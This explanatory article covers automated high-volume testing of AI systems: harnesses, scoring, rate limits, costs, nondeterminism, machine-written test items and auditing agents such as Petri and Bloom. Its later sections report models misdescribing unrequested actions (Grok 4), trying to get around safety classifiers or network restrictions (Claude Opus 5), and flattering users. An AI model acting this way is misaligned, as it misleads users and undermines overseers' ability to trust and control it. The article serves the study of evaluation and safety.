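# Automated high-volume testing of AI systems and its limits

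## The stages of an automated test

In an automated test of an AI system, a program sends the system a question, saves the reply and passes it to other software for scoring. Nobody has to type the questions or mark the answers, so a test can cover thousands of questions an hour.

Researchers usually call this automated evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Best Practice* (July 2026), defines the term as evaluation with scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". The definition restricts only who marks the answers, so people may still write the questions, choose the settings and study the results, and they usually do.

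People first tested AI models by reading their outputs. Huyen writes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that until recently human experts were the final judges of many models, so a fraud detector was good if it matched professional fraud analysts. The analysts could label a set of transactions once, and a program could then compare each new model's predictions with those labels, so that nobody had to read them all. Researchers came to share such sets of questions and answers as benchmarks, which quickly became too easy for new models. GLUE, a 2018 test of language understanding, lasted about a year before SuperGLUE replaced it, and MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, largely gave way to MMLU-Pro in 2024. Research groups also wrote their own code to run the same benchmark and got different results. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language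 Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) cite a comparison of three implementations of MMLU that gave widely different scores and even ranked the models differently. According to an earlier version of the paper, their group had often struggled to reproduce published results, so it built the Language Model Evaluation Harness, first released in 2021. A harness is the software that sends questions to the system under test, records the answers and calls the scorer. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are newer harnesses that include many public benchmarks.

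### Two questions on their way through a test

Testers call a single question or task an item. A closed item has a fixed set of possible answers, as in this made-up example, the planet item: "Which planet has the shortest year? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth." An open-ended item has many acceptable answers, as in a second made-up example, the deposit item: "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of a stain on the carpet. What should I do?"

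**Writing the item.** For the planet item, the author writes the question, four options and a key, the letter B. The key records a human judgement in advance, so no one has to repeat it however many models are tested. The deposit item has no such key, so its author can instead write a rubric, a set of criteria for scoring an answer. In the Network's glossary, a rubric has separate scoring levels, each with explicit criteria, and subject experts help to develop it. A rubric for the deposit item might reserve the top level for answers that tell the tenant to ask for the deductions in writing, mention photographs from move-in day, and cite no made-up laws.

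Closed items also need careful implementation. Biderman and colleagues point out that almost every question in ARC, a widely used benchmark, has four options, but one has five. Code that assumes four will mishandle it. They add that implementing a single benchmark well can take a researcher many hours.

**Sending the items.** The harness wraps each of the two items in a prompt, adds settings such as the temperature (how random the choice of words is), and sends everything to the model. One attempt by a model at one item is called a run. The Network advises evaluators to make several runs per item because a model's replies vary between runs, even at temperature zero.

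The style of the prompt can change a model's score substantially. Biderman and colleagues put the same questions from the harder part of ARC to several models in two common prompt styles. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 50.1% with the first style and 72.4% with the second, while Falcon-7B, a model of similar size, fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. A score therefore describes a model together with a prompt, and two testers who each used a different style could rank these models differently. Adjusting the prompt until the model does well is legitimate if the aim is to learn what the model can do. The Network asks evaluators to make those adjustments on separate items from those used for the reported result, and it counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

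**Recording the answer.** The model may answer the planet item with a single letter and the deposit item with up to 300 words. The harness saves both replies in a transcript, which is the full record of a run: the instructions, the model's visible reasoning, any tool use and the final answer. Transcripts are much longer when the system under test is an agent, an AI model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser.

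A saved answer is of little use without a record of how it was produced. The Network recommends storing the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code with each transcript. The provider matters because two companies can serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance when one of them compresses the model to save money.

**Scoring.** A scorer is whatever turns an answer into a score. For the planet item, a few lines of code can find the letter in the reply and compare it with B. The deposit item has no set answer to compare with, so a person or another language model has to read the 300 words of advice and decide whether they are good. Testers call a language model in this role a judge.

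**Reading and interpreting the results.** The harness averages the scores, and someone then has to interpret the average. Even for closed items, there is more than one way to calculate it. Biderman and colleagues note that averaging MMLU over all its questions gives a result several percentage points away from averaging the scores of its 57 subjects, and testers often don't report which method they used. An average also doesn't show why a model failed. The Network wants evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs, because a low score can come from a misread instruction, a formatting slip or a partly hidden refusal to answer.

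All of this applies to the deposit item as well. If a judge gave the scores, someone must also check them. The standard way is to compare a sample of the scores with human labels, which are scores given by people and used as the reference. Faster computers do not reduce the time people need for this work.

### Why advice has no answer key

The deposit question is open-ended, and Huyen explains that such tasks have too many possible correct responses for anyone to compile a complete list. A program therefore cannot grade answers by checking them against one.

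A shorter list would be enough if a program could recognise rewordings of the answers already on it. Biderman and colleagues call the obstacle the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and they say the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the language models that testers want to evaluate.

Older programs tried to get by without understanding. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the short sequences of words that an answer shares with a reference text. They are cheap, and in principle they return the same score every time. But consider two pieces of advice on the deposit:

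- "Ask your landlord in writing for an itemised list of deductions."
- "Send him a letter requesting a breakdown of what he withheld."

They recommend the same step but share only one word, "of". "You may withhold your rent" and "You may not withhold your rent" differ by only one word but contradict each other, and a tenant who acted on the wrong one could lose the flat. Counting shared words would rate the pair that disagrees as far more similar than the pair that agrees.

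Advice is even harder to score than the Key Problem suggests, because two good answers can mean different things. One might send the tenant to a free arbitration service, and another might help draft a firm letter. So even a scorer that could perfectly detect equivalent sentences would also need a standard for what makes advice good.

Biderman and colleagues group the workarounds for this problem into three kinds. A tester can narrow the task until a program can check it, for example by turning the deposit item into a multiple-choice question about the tenant's best first step. The answers are then easy to score, but the test measures whether a model can recognize good advice among four options, while users need a model that can write it. Some tasks, unlike giving advice, avoid this trade-off because a program can test the product directly. Computer code is the main example, since a program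 can run it and check whether it works.

A tester can also pay people to read the answers. Experts are the obvious people to judge advice, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes, particularly on complex matters such as factual accuracy. Well-written answers are harder to check. Huyen observes that gibberish is easy to reject, but checking a coherent summary of a book may require reading the book.

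The remaining option is automatic grading, increasingly with a language model as the judge. This can be circular, because a model that has learned something false about rental deposits may give bad advice when tested and approve the same advice when judging. A rubric written by a housing lawyer can give the judge knowledge that the tested model lacked, but testers have to measure how much this helps for each judge and each kind of question.

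The Network warns that the decision to automate can push evaluators towards qualities that a machine can easily score and away from the quality they set out to measure. It therefore asks them to treat automated grading as a design choice that needs a reason.

### What the official guidance covers

The Network, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It wrote its document for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI systems they did not build. The practices mainly concern the middle of the process: choosing existing tests, setting up prompts, running the test, keeping logs and finding bugs. The document covers both multiple-choice and open-ended tests, but not writing new tests or interpreting the results. It also excludes tests of agents,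 deliberate attempts to break a system's safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. Many of the practices also apply to agents, but the Network refers readers elsewhere for the additional problems that agents raise.

Much of this builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It therefore extends to the last stage, which the Network's document leaves out. The draft also covers agents,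 though its main subject is what models can do. In their comments, researchers at Princeton University objected that accuracy alone is too narrow an objective and urged NIST to give reliability equal standing.

NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2 by late November 2026. In June, its list of news from the responsible centre included two later documents in the series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but no final AI 800-2, and the Network was still citing the initial draft in July. The centre has since changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its newest draft, which NIST announced on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), deals with a different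 kind of evaluation. All these documents are voluntary guidance.

### An invented test of 20,000 prompts

In a hypothetical example, a company has built an assistant that gives everyday advice on housing, money and health. Before release, a test harness sends it 20,000 open-ended prompts, including the deposit question, and saves one answer to each.

In this invented test, a hypothetical marker with perfect judgement and unlimited time reads all 20,000 answers. The marker finds an ordinary error in 8% of them (1,600 answers), such as an out-of-date fee or a form the user does not need. Another 0.1% (20 answers) contain a serious error, such as telling a tenant to stop paying rent where that would give the landlord grounds for eviction. The company also worries about catastrophic errors, such as medical advice that kills the person who follows it, but the marker finds none.

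Nothing in the company's files distinguishes the 20 serious errors from the 18,380 replies with no error. Most of the 20,000 saved replies are fluent and several paragraphs long.

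## Sending many queries at once: speed, access and cost

The harness has to collect the 20,000 replies in the invented test before anyone can score them. If each reply takes 20 seconds and the harness waits for it before sending the next query, this takes 400,000 seconds, or more than four and a half days. But no reply depends on any other, so the harness can send many queries at once.

### The query loop

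The harness first puts all the prompts in a queue. It sends some of them to the provider, the company that runs the model, and whenever a reply comes back it saves the reply and sends the next prompt. Requests still waiting for a reply are "in flight". Their number determines the throughput, which is the number of runs completed per unit of time:

throughput = requests in flight ÷ seconds per answer

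If 100 requests run at once and each answer takes 20 seconds, five answers arrive every second, and a test of 20,000 queries takes about 67 minutes. With 1,000 requests at once, it would take under seven minutes. The provider's rate limit, a cap on how much a customer may send in a given time, usually prevents this. *Model Concurrency*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's harness Inspect, names these caps as the main limit on speed, ahead of the tester's own computers or network.

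Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate per-minute caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. For simplicity, suppose the provider has a single limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, and each prompt and its reply together use 1,500 tokens. The test then needs 30 million tokens, which takes 150 minutes however many requests the company sends at once. Finishing in 67 minutes would take 450,000 tokens a minute, more than twice the limit. About 45 simultaneous requests already use the full allowance, so the company would not finish sooner by sending 100.

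A harness can hit a rate limit even when its average request rate is below it. Anthropic refills a customer's allowance continuously and may enforce 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a burst of 60 can trigger errors. It describes its limits as maximums and doesn't guarantee that customers can reach them.

When the harness exceeds a limit, the provider returns an error and the harness must retry later. Inspect starts with 20 requests in flight per model and doubles the number until the first such error. It then cuts the number by a fifth, at most once every 15 seconds, and raises it again by about 5% at a time. If the provider's servers fail for some other reason, Inspect stops raising the number but doesn't cut it, because lighter traffic from one customer won't end an outage. Inspect waits longer before each retry of a failing request, from three seconds at first to about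 25 minutes by the tenth attempt, so a few prompts can hold up a test long after the rest have finished.

Slow retries are still better than none. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a large comparison of AI agents, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) warn that an agent may hit a rate limit without retrying or reporting the error. The test software then marks the missing answer as wrong. If this happened to 600 of the 20,000 prompts, the assistant's measured failure rate could rise by three percentage points even though it gave no more bad advice.

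A harness can avoid sending the same request twice by keeping a cache, a store of earlier answers it can reuse. UK AISI's *Caching* recommends this for testers who are still adjusting their scorer, since they can apply each new version to the same answers without paying for them again. But a cache that didn't distinguish between repeats would spoil repeated runs, because the second run of the deposit item would just be a copy of the first. In a 2024 version of the manual, UK AISI avoids this by including the repeat number in the description of each request, so only the same repeat can reuse the answer.

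Testers can pay less if they can wait for results. Several providers accept large batches of requests for later processing, and UK AISI's *Batch Mode* puts the typical price at half the normal one, with higher rate limits. Most batches come back within an hour, though some take up to 24 hours. Batch processing would suit the invented test well, because the tester doesn't need the answer to the deposit item within 20 seconds.

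Throughout the loop, the harness logs the details needed to reproduce each answer. The Network advises evaluators to label each run by its purpose, so that debugging results don't end up in the final score. It also recommends small runs on part of the data before the full test. A formatting bug costs little if it is found after 50 prompts, but if it is found after 20,000, the company may have to pay for the whole test again.

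### Why a long agent run stays long

The advice prompts can be sent in parallel because they are independent, but each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones. An agent fixing a program has to see the result of one command before it can choose the next, so its requests must go out one after another. A hundred eight-hour runs can finish in eight hours if they all start together, but running them in parallel doesn't shorten any single run.

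Tests with runs of this length are now common. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, lists several. RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, gives an agent up to eight hours for each of seven tasks. PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published papers, allows 12 hours per paper, and MLE-Bench allows 24 hours per data-science competition. In these tests the agent often trains a model of its own, and a faster language model would speed up the agent's decisions but not that training.

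Kapoor and colleagues cut their testing time from weeks to hours by running many agents at the same time on hundreds of rented virtual machines, though testing still took at least as long as the longest run. Each agent also needs an environment to work in, usually an isolated copy of a computer system, so a tester with few machines may run out of processors before reaching the provider's rate limit.

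The cheap delayed batches suit agents poorly. If every step waits an hour for its batch, a 50-step run takes more than two days. Running everything in parallel also makes measurements of how long an agent takes to do a task unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues recorded these times but did not trust them, because rate limits and busy servers had slowed some runs. To get reliable times, they would have had to run the tasks one by one, which would again have taken weeks.

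### What a test costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of less than $2 each, but the cost of a particular test can differ greatly from that average. The figures below show the cost of running one agent on a whole benchmark, and Hugging Face took them from the Leaderboard in April 2026.

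| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Cheapest | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 | $77 |
| SciCode | 338 scientific programming problems | $0.12 | $625 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web research | $7.80 | $2,829 |

Token prices explain part of the spread. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rest comes mainly from how many tokens an agent uses, which depends heavily on its scaffold (the prompts, tools and control software around the model). On Online Mind2Web, one scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another with GPT-5 cost $171 and solved 42%. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that benchmark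 because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

Scoring can also be a large part of the cost. PaperBench has 20 papers and 8,316 grading criteria. Hugging Face puts the cost of running an agent based on OpenAI's o1 model at $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all. Grading with a small model, o3-mini, adds $66 per paper, or $1,320. Grading with o1 would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600, which is about twice the cost of the runs being graded. A cheaper version of PaperBench reduces the total to about $4,200 by checking the agent's code without running it, but it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

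Most of these sums pay for a single attempt at each task. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so measuring reliability requires repeated attempts. Eight attempts per task would raise the Leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. By April 2026 the Leaderboard had grown to 26,597 runs, and its team had paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

Many of the models behind these prices date from 2025, and prices for a given level of performance fall quickly. In a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) put the fall at nine-fold to 900-fold a year. But testers mostly want to examine the newest models, which often do better with more computing. Cottier thought that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year. He argued that if testers skip it, they may not notice a new ability until it is cheap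 enough for many people to use.

Testing such models may have no single cost. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, treats an agent's score as a function of the money spent on it. If the score levels off early, the tester can spend up to that point and stop. If it keeps rising, any budget is partly arbitrary, and a low score may reflect the tester's budget more than the model's ability. Readers can't tell whether it does if a report gives the score without the budget.

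### Shortening the test

Testers can save money by asking fewer questions. This works well for static tests, which have fixed questions and need one reply to each, because many of the questions are redundant. If every model answers a question correctly, that question doesn't help rank them. If two questions produce the same passes and failures across models, testers need only one of them.

tinyBenchmarks, a method for choosing which items to keep, uses item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for school and university exams. In a common version of the theory, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

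P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Results from earlier models supply a and b for every item. A new model then has to answer only a small selection, from which the tester estimates its ability and predicts its score on the full test. According to Hugging Face, tinyBenchmarks reduced the 14,000 questions of MMLU to 100 with an error of about 2%.

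Perlitz and colleagues similarly reduced the computation needed for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. They proposed testing every model with little computation and running the tests that need more only on models near the top.

All of this relies on the same items being hard for new models as for old ones. It is also better suited to estimating an average score or a ranking than to finding rare failures. If the company drew 100 of its 20,000 prompts at random, it would miss all 20 serious errors about nine times in ten. Choosing the items that best separate strong models from weak ones would not solve this, because a generally strong assistant can still give one tenant disastrous advice.

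Agent tests can be shortened much less. Ndzomga kept only tasks that earlier agents had solved between 30% and 70% of the time, since tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish them. This made the tests 2 to 3.5 times smaller while preserving the agents' ranking, even with new scaffolds and later models. Hugging Face attributes the small reduction to the tasks, which are long runs whose results can vary between attempts, so a ranking based on only a few of them may reflect luck.

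Agent benchmarks also have fewer tasks to cut. MMLU would still have more than 100 questions if 99% were removed, while PaperBench has only 20 papers in total. Dropping half of those papers would halve the cost, but each remaining run could still take 12 hours.

### Shared access for outside testers

A provider's limits can hold back even a tester with enough money to run more queries. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for customers on the highest tier, and that larger tests needed special approval. Limits also apply to whole organisations, according to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, so two teams at one institute may share one allowance.

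Testers who examine models before release can face tighter restrictions. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that they often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. They soon reach its usage caps and can't finish large or thorough tests in the time they have. Some said that time had shrunk from weeks to days.

If four groups equally shared the invented limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, the company's 150-minute test would take ten hours, which is inconvenient but manageable. The Leaderboard's runs used 2.5 billion tokens, and at a quarter of the limit they would take about 35 days. Agent tests are slow both because a long run can't be split up and because a low shared limit stops the tester from making up the time by starting many runs together.

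Axios gives no figures for the limits, so it is unclear how much testing was lost. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the restrictions result from the arrangement being voluntary. Companies choose whether to let outsiders test an unreleased model, and testers who want to be invited back have to stay on good terms with them.

### When the same question gets a different answer

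The model behind a service can change during a test. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version on the day that version came out and kept the old name. Kapoor and colleagues point out that results from before and after the switch appear under the same label but are not comparable. They also found that OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various providers, could by default send successive requests to copies of the same model that were compressed to different degrees.

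A model can also perform badly because the software running it is faulty or formats prompts incorrectly. The Network calls this degraded serving and warns that average scores may not reveal it. It suggests trying a few items first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. A large gap is a reason to investigate. A small fault could still go unnoticed, and a model that nobody outside the company has tested may have no independent score.

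An unchanged model can answer the same question differently, even at temperature zero, where it always picks the token with the highest score. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how close the probabilities of two candidate words can be. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of about 50% and "have" about 44%. In another run on the same question, both were at almost 47%, with "have" ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the two answers differed from that word on.

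Other customers' requests can change the order of addition. Providers save money by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order for a batch of eight than for a batch of 32. (These batches form within moments on the provider's machines and are separate from the half-price delayed kind.) LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch size the largest source of such differences. A tenant's question may therefore get a different answer at a busy hour than at night.

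Some explanations put more weight on the timing of parallel calculations within the chip. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputes this. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the company argues that the individual calculations can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users cannot control which batch their request joins. The company's own experiment supports that view. *GYROval* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. When the company switched to software that gives the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

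To see how much this affects scores, Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 hardware set-ups that differed in the type and number of chips and in batch size. The effect was largest in a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering. On a test of 30 competition maths problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the set-ups, or fewer than three problems. On a larger maths test, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. Large tests average out much of the noise, though individual answers still change. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are far smaller than today's leading ones, whose scores may vary more or less.

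Higher numerical precision removed almost all the variation in these experiments, but it needs more memory and computing. *GYROval* reports that using software whose output doesn't depend on batch size reduces throughput by about a third, which would lengthen the 67-minute test to about 100 minutes. Only testers who run the model themselves can use either remedy, because commercial providers don't currently promise identical answers.

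The same instability affects language models used as judges. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) notes that people who use one for scoring, or rerun old tests to check a new version, often assume that the same input will give the same output. If a company changes its assistant and a few scores move, the cause could be the change, the judge or the other requests on the server that day.

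Rare errors are hard to investigate for the same reason. An engineer might resend the rent prompt to find out why the assistant told a tenant to stop paying, and get sound advice instead. This doesn't show that the fault is gone, and the saved transcript may be the only evidence that it occurred.

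## Generating test cases by machine, and how much they cover

The company in the invented test needs 20,000 prompts. A housing adviser who spent five minutes on each would take 1,667 hours to write them, which is most of a working year. Programs and language models can write them much faster, but a large set may repeat the same few situations.

### Filling in a template

The simplest generator is a template, which doesn't require AI. A person writes a sentence with gaps and a list of fillers for each gap, and a program produces every combination. A template for the deposit item might be: "My landlord in [city] is keeping my deposit on a [type of home] after [length of tenancy] because of [reason]. What should I do?" Twenty cities and ten fillers for each of the other gaps give 20,000 prompts.

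Templates are good for controlled comparisons. If a tester changes only the city, keeping the law the same, and the advice consistently gets worse, the city is the likely cause. But a template can produce nonsense, such as a carpet stain in a flat with bare floorboards. And all 20,000 prompts are polite questions about a withheld deposit, so they don't cover other situations, such as a tenant whose landlord has changed the locks.

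### Asking a model for test items

A language model can write more varied items. The tester describes the kind of item, perhaps adds a few examples, and asks for several hundred. A filter, often a second model, then discards items that are off-topic, repeated or labeled with the wrong answer.

Perez and colleagues made this method well known in 2022 with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had models write 154 sets of test items, from plain yes/no questions to items that needed several rounds of writing and filtering. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. Crowd workers agreed with 90–100% of the models' answer keys. At the lower end of that range, a closed test of 20,000 items would have 2,000 disputed keys. The test would still correctly rank two models of very different ability, but the disputed keys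 would hide a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers.

A filter won't catch every incorrect answer key, because it can make the same mistakes as the generator, just as a judge can with the model it scores.

The choice of generator and its setup also affect the test. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had several models write political questions to test for bias. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Letting the generator search the web made the questions more neutral, and showing it politically charged examples produced charged questions on both sides. Two testers using the same definition of bias could therefore give an assistant quite different tests.

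Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends having a model extend and vary a good set of existing examples, then checking the results with subject experts and against logs of real use. This takes human time, but much less than writing every item by hand.

### Simulated users

People who ask for advice often reply to the first answer. A fixed list of messages can't test these exchanges well, because a sensible second message depends on what the assistant has just said. Testers can instead use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person asking. They give it a character, a goal and some facts, and it writes each new message after reading the assistant's last reply.

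For example, a simulated tenant might say she wants to stop paying rent, but mention that her lease runs until June only if the assistant asks. Testers can then see whether the assistant asks about the lease, and whether it gives in when she complains for the fifth time. Neither would show up in a test with one reply per prompt.

The simulation can go wrong if the model plays a tenant who is more articulate and patient than most, or reveals every fact in its first message. The model may also get its own story wrong, as simulated customers did in τ-bench, a customer-service test.

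Conversations also vary between repeats, because a small change in one reply affects everything after it. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores hardly changed for scenarios that nearly always or almost never produced the behaviour they were looking for. Scores for scenarios in the middle of the range varied a lot, so a single run of such a scenario is weak evidence.

### Auditing agents

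A person gives an auditing agent a short description of what to look for. The agent then invents a situation, plays the user and everyone else in it, and adapts to the answers of the model being tested. Anthropic has built two widely used tools of this kind, Petri and Bloom.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models. The auditor runs the scenario, the target is the model under test, and a judge scores the transcript afterwards. If asked to "see whether the assistant will help a landlord invent damage", the auditor might write standing instructions that make the target an assistant at a small letting agency, then play the landlord. If the target tries to open the photographs from move-in day, the auditor makes up what they show. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Anthropic said at the launch that a researcher could test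 an idea about a model's behaviour with "only minutes of hands-on effort".

Petri looks for many kinds of trouble, while Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Bloom works in four stages. An agent first studies the description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, then writes detailed scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Next it runs the scenarios with the target, simulating the users and tools. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and Bloom reports the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

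Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could detect differences they created on purpose. They gave a model secret instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery, and compared it with the same model without those instructions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

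The same experiments also showed that scores can depend heavily on which model is the auditor. One quirk was a tendency to become peppier as a conversation went on. With other models as the auditor, the altered model scored about six points above the ordinary one on this quirk, but with GPT-5 the gap was only one point. A low score can therefore mean that the target behaves well or that the auditor was bad at drawing the behaviour out.

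In both tools, the target's actions have no real consequences when the auditor invents their results. Gupta and colleagues also advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a proof is right, because the judge may not be able to tell. When two test cases must differ by exactly one word, a template is a better choice than Bloom because it can guarantee this.

Petri is now in its third version, which lets testers adjust the auditor and the target separately and includes Bloom for closer study of single behaviours. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, dates the release and the handover to May 2026.

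### What these audits ran and found

Anthropic runs 2,300 audit sessions on each model and scores them on about 30 aspects of behaviour, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the company's method. The sessions come from roughly 1,150 scenario descriptions, all written by people. The automated auditor supplies the dialogue and detail, but the range of situations still depends heavily on what Anthropic's staff thought to include.

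The public version of Petri is smaller. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios once on every target model, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges scored each transcript, so each model received 1,086 scores from only 181 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the models of the time. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribing them when questioned.

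Newer models do better, at least on these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes it as the company's most aligned model to date on the audit and says it cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. But when Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to use a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored. A test of 2,300 ordinary requests would most likely contain no such case. Audits can find rare behaviour because auditors write scenarios to provoke it, but for the same reason the scores don't show how common the behaviour is among users. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out a behaviour, which it describes as "largely arbitrary".

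People check only a small part of this material. Bloom's published benchmarks cover four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 transcripts for each combination, or 19,200 transcripts. To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, about one for every 480 in the benchmarks, though the 40 came from a range of behaviours and set-ups and were not a random sample of the benchmarks. The researchers also read transcripts while developing the tool, as Anthropic did when it revised Petri's scenarios. This kind of reading can catch a flaw that affects many runs but may easily miss one that affects a few.

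### Volume and coverage

A test's volume is the number of items in it, and its coverage is how much of the range of relevant situations those items reach. In Bloom, for example, a set of 50 tests with diversity set to 0.2 contains ten distinct scenarios, each with four variations. Raising the total to 500 at the same setting would give 100 distinct scenarios. Making 49 variations of each of the original ten would also give 500 tests, but still only ten scenarios. Variations help show whether a result depends on a detail, but they don't introduce new kinds of problem, and they add less statistical information than the same number of unrelated items.

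The Network also points out that if items are diverse, a quirk that some of them share is less likely to distort the result.

Testers can measure coverage with a grid. Singapore AISI suggests listing all the relevant categories and variations first and then choosing items from each. The company might list 40 topics, five kinds of user and ten languages, which makes 2,000 cells. If 20,000 prompts are spread evenly, each cell gets ten. But if a generator writes 90% of its prompts in English, the 1,800 cells for the other nine languages share 2,000 prompts, or about one each. The total number of prompts is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show the difference. A grid can reveal gaps only in the categories and variations somebody listed. If no one thought to distinguish users who paste in a threatening letter from users who describe it, the grid won't show that prompts containing the letters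 are missing.

A tester can also let software look for similar items. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, arranged so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a program groups the ones that lie close together. Counting the groups is not enough, since most prompts may fall into a few of them. A formula that ecologists use for the diversity of species corrects for this:

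effective number of groups = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here each p is the share of prompts in one group. If 20,000 prompts are spread evenly over 100 groups, the effective number is 100. If half of them are about deposits and the other 99 groups share the rest equally, it falls to about four. This number depends on how close two prompts must be to count as similar, and prompts with similar meanings don't necessarily test the same weakness. "May I withhold my rent?" and "May I withhold my rent if the council has condemned the flat?" might land in one group but need different advice.

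Comparing the test set with real use is a better check on what a grid or a grouping leaves out. If the company has records of actual questions, it can work out what share of them have a close match in the test set, then write more items in the areas where few do. But a test that mirrors real use contains very few items about rare situations. If one user in 2,000 asks about stopping rent payments, 20,000 representative prompts will include about ten such questions. Testers who worry about that advice need to write more of them, and must not treat the failure rate on the enlarged set as the rate in ordinary use. Similarly, adversarial testing, which looks for inputs that make a model misbehave, can show that a failure is possible but not how often users will meet it.

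### Why a generator repeats itself

A model asked to write a tenant's problem tends to pick a typical one, such as a deposit, a broken boiler or a noisy neighbour. If the harness sends the same request 1,000 times, no copy has a record of what the others produced, so the common ideas keep recurring. Raising the temperature mostly varies the wording. The tester can add earlier items to the request and ask for something different, or give each request its own topic and character from the grid. Both methods help, but the second gets its variety from a grid that a person still has to make. Gupta and colleagues concluded that models still needed deliberate structure around them to write diverse and interesting tests.

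Anthropic says that most of the time spent on new scenarios for Petri goes into thinking up a wide range of them. Its staff draw on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They then write rough drafts, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and revise. If a description is vague, the auditor fills in the missing details, often implausibly.

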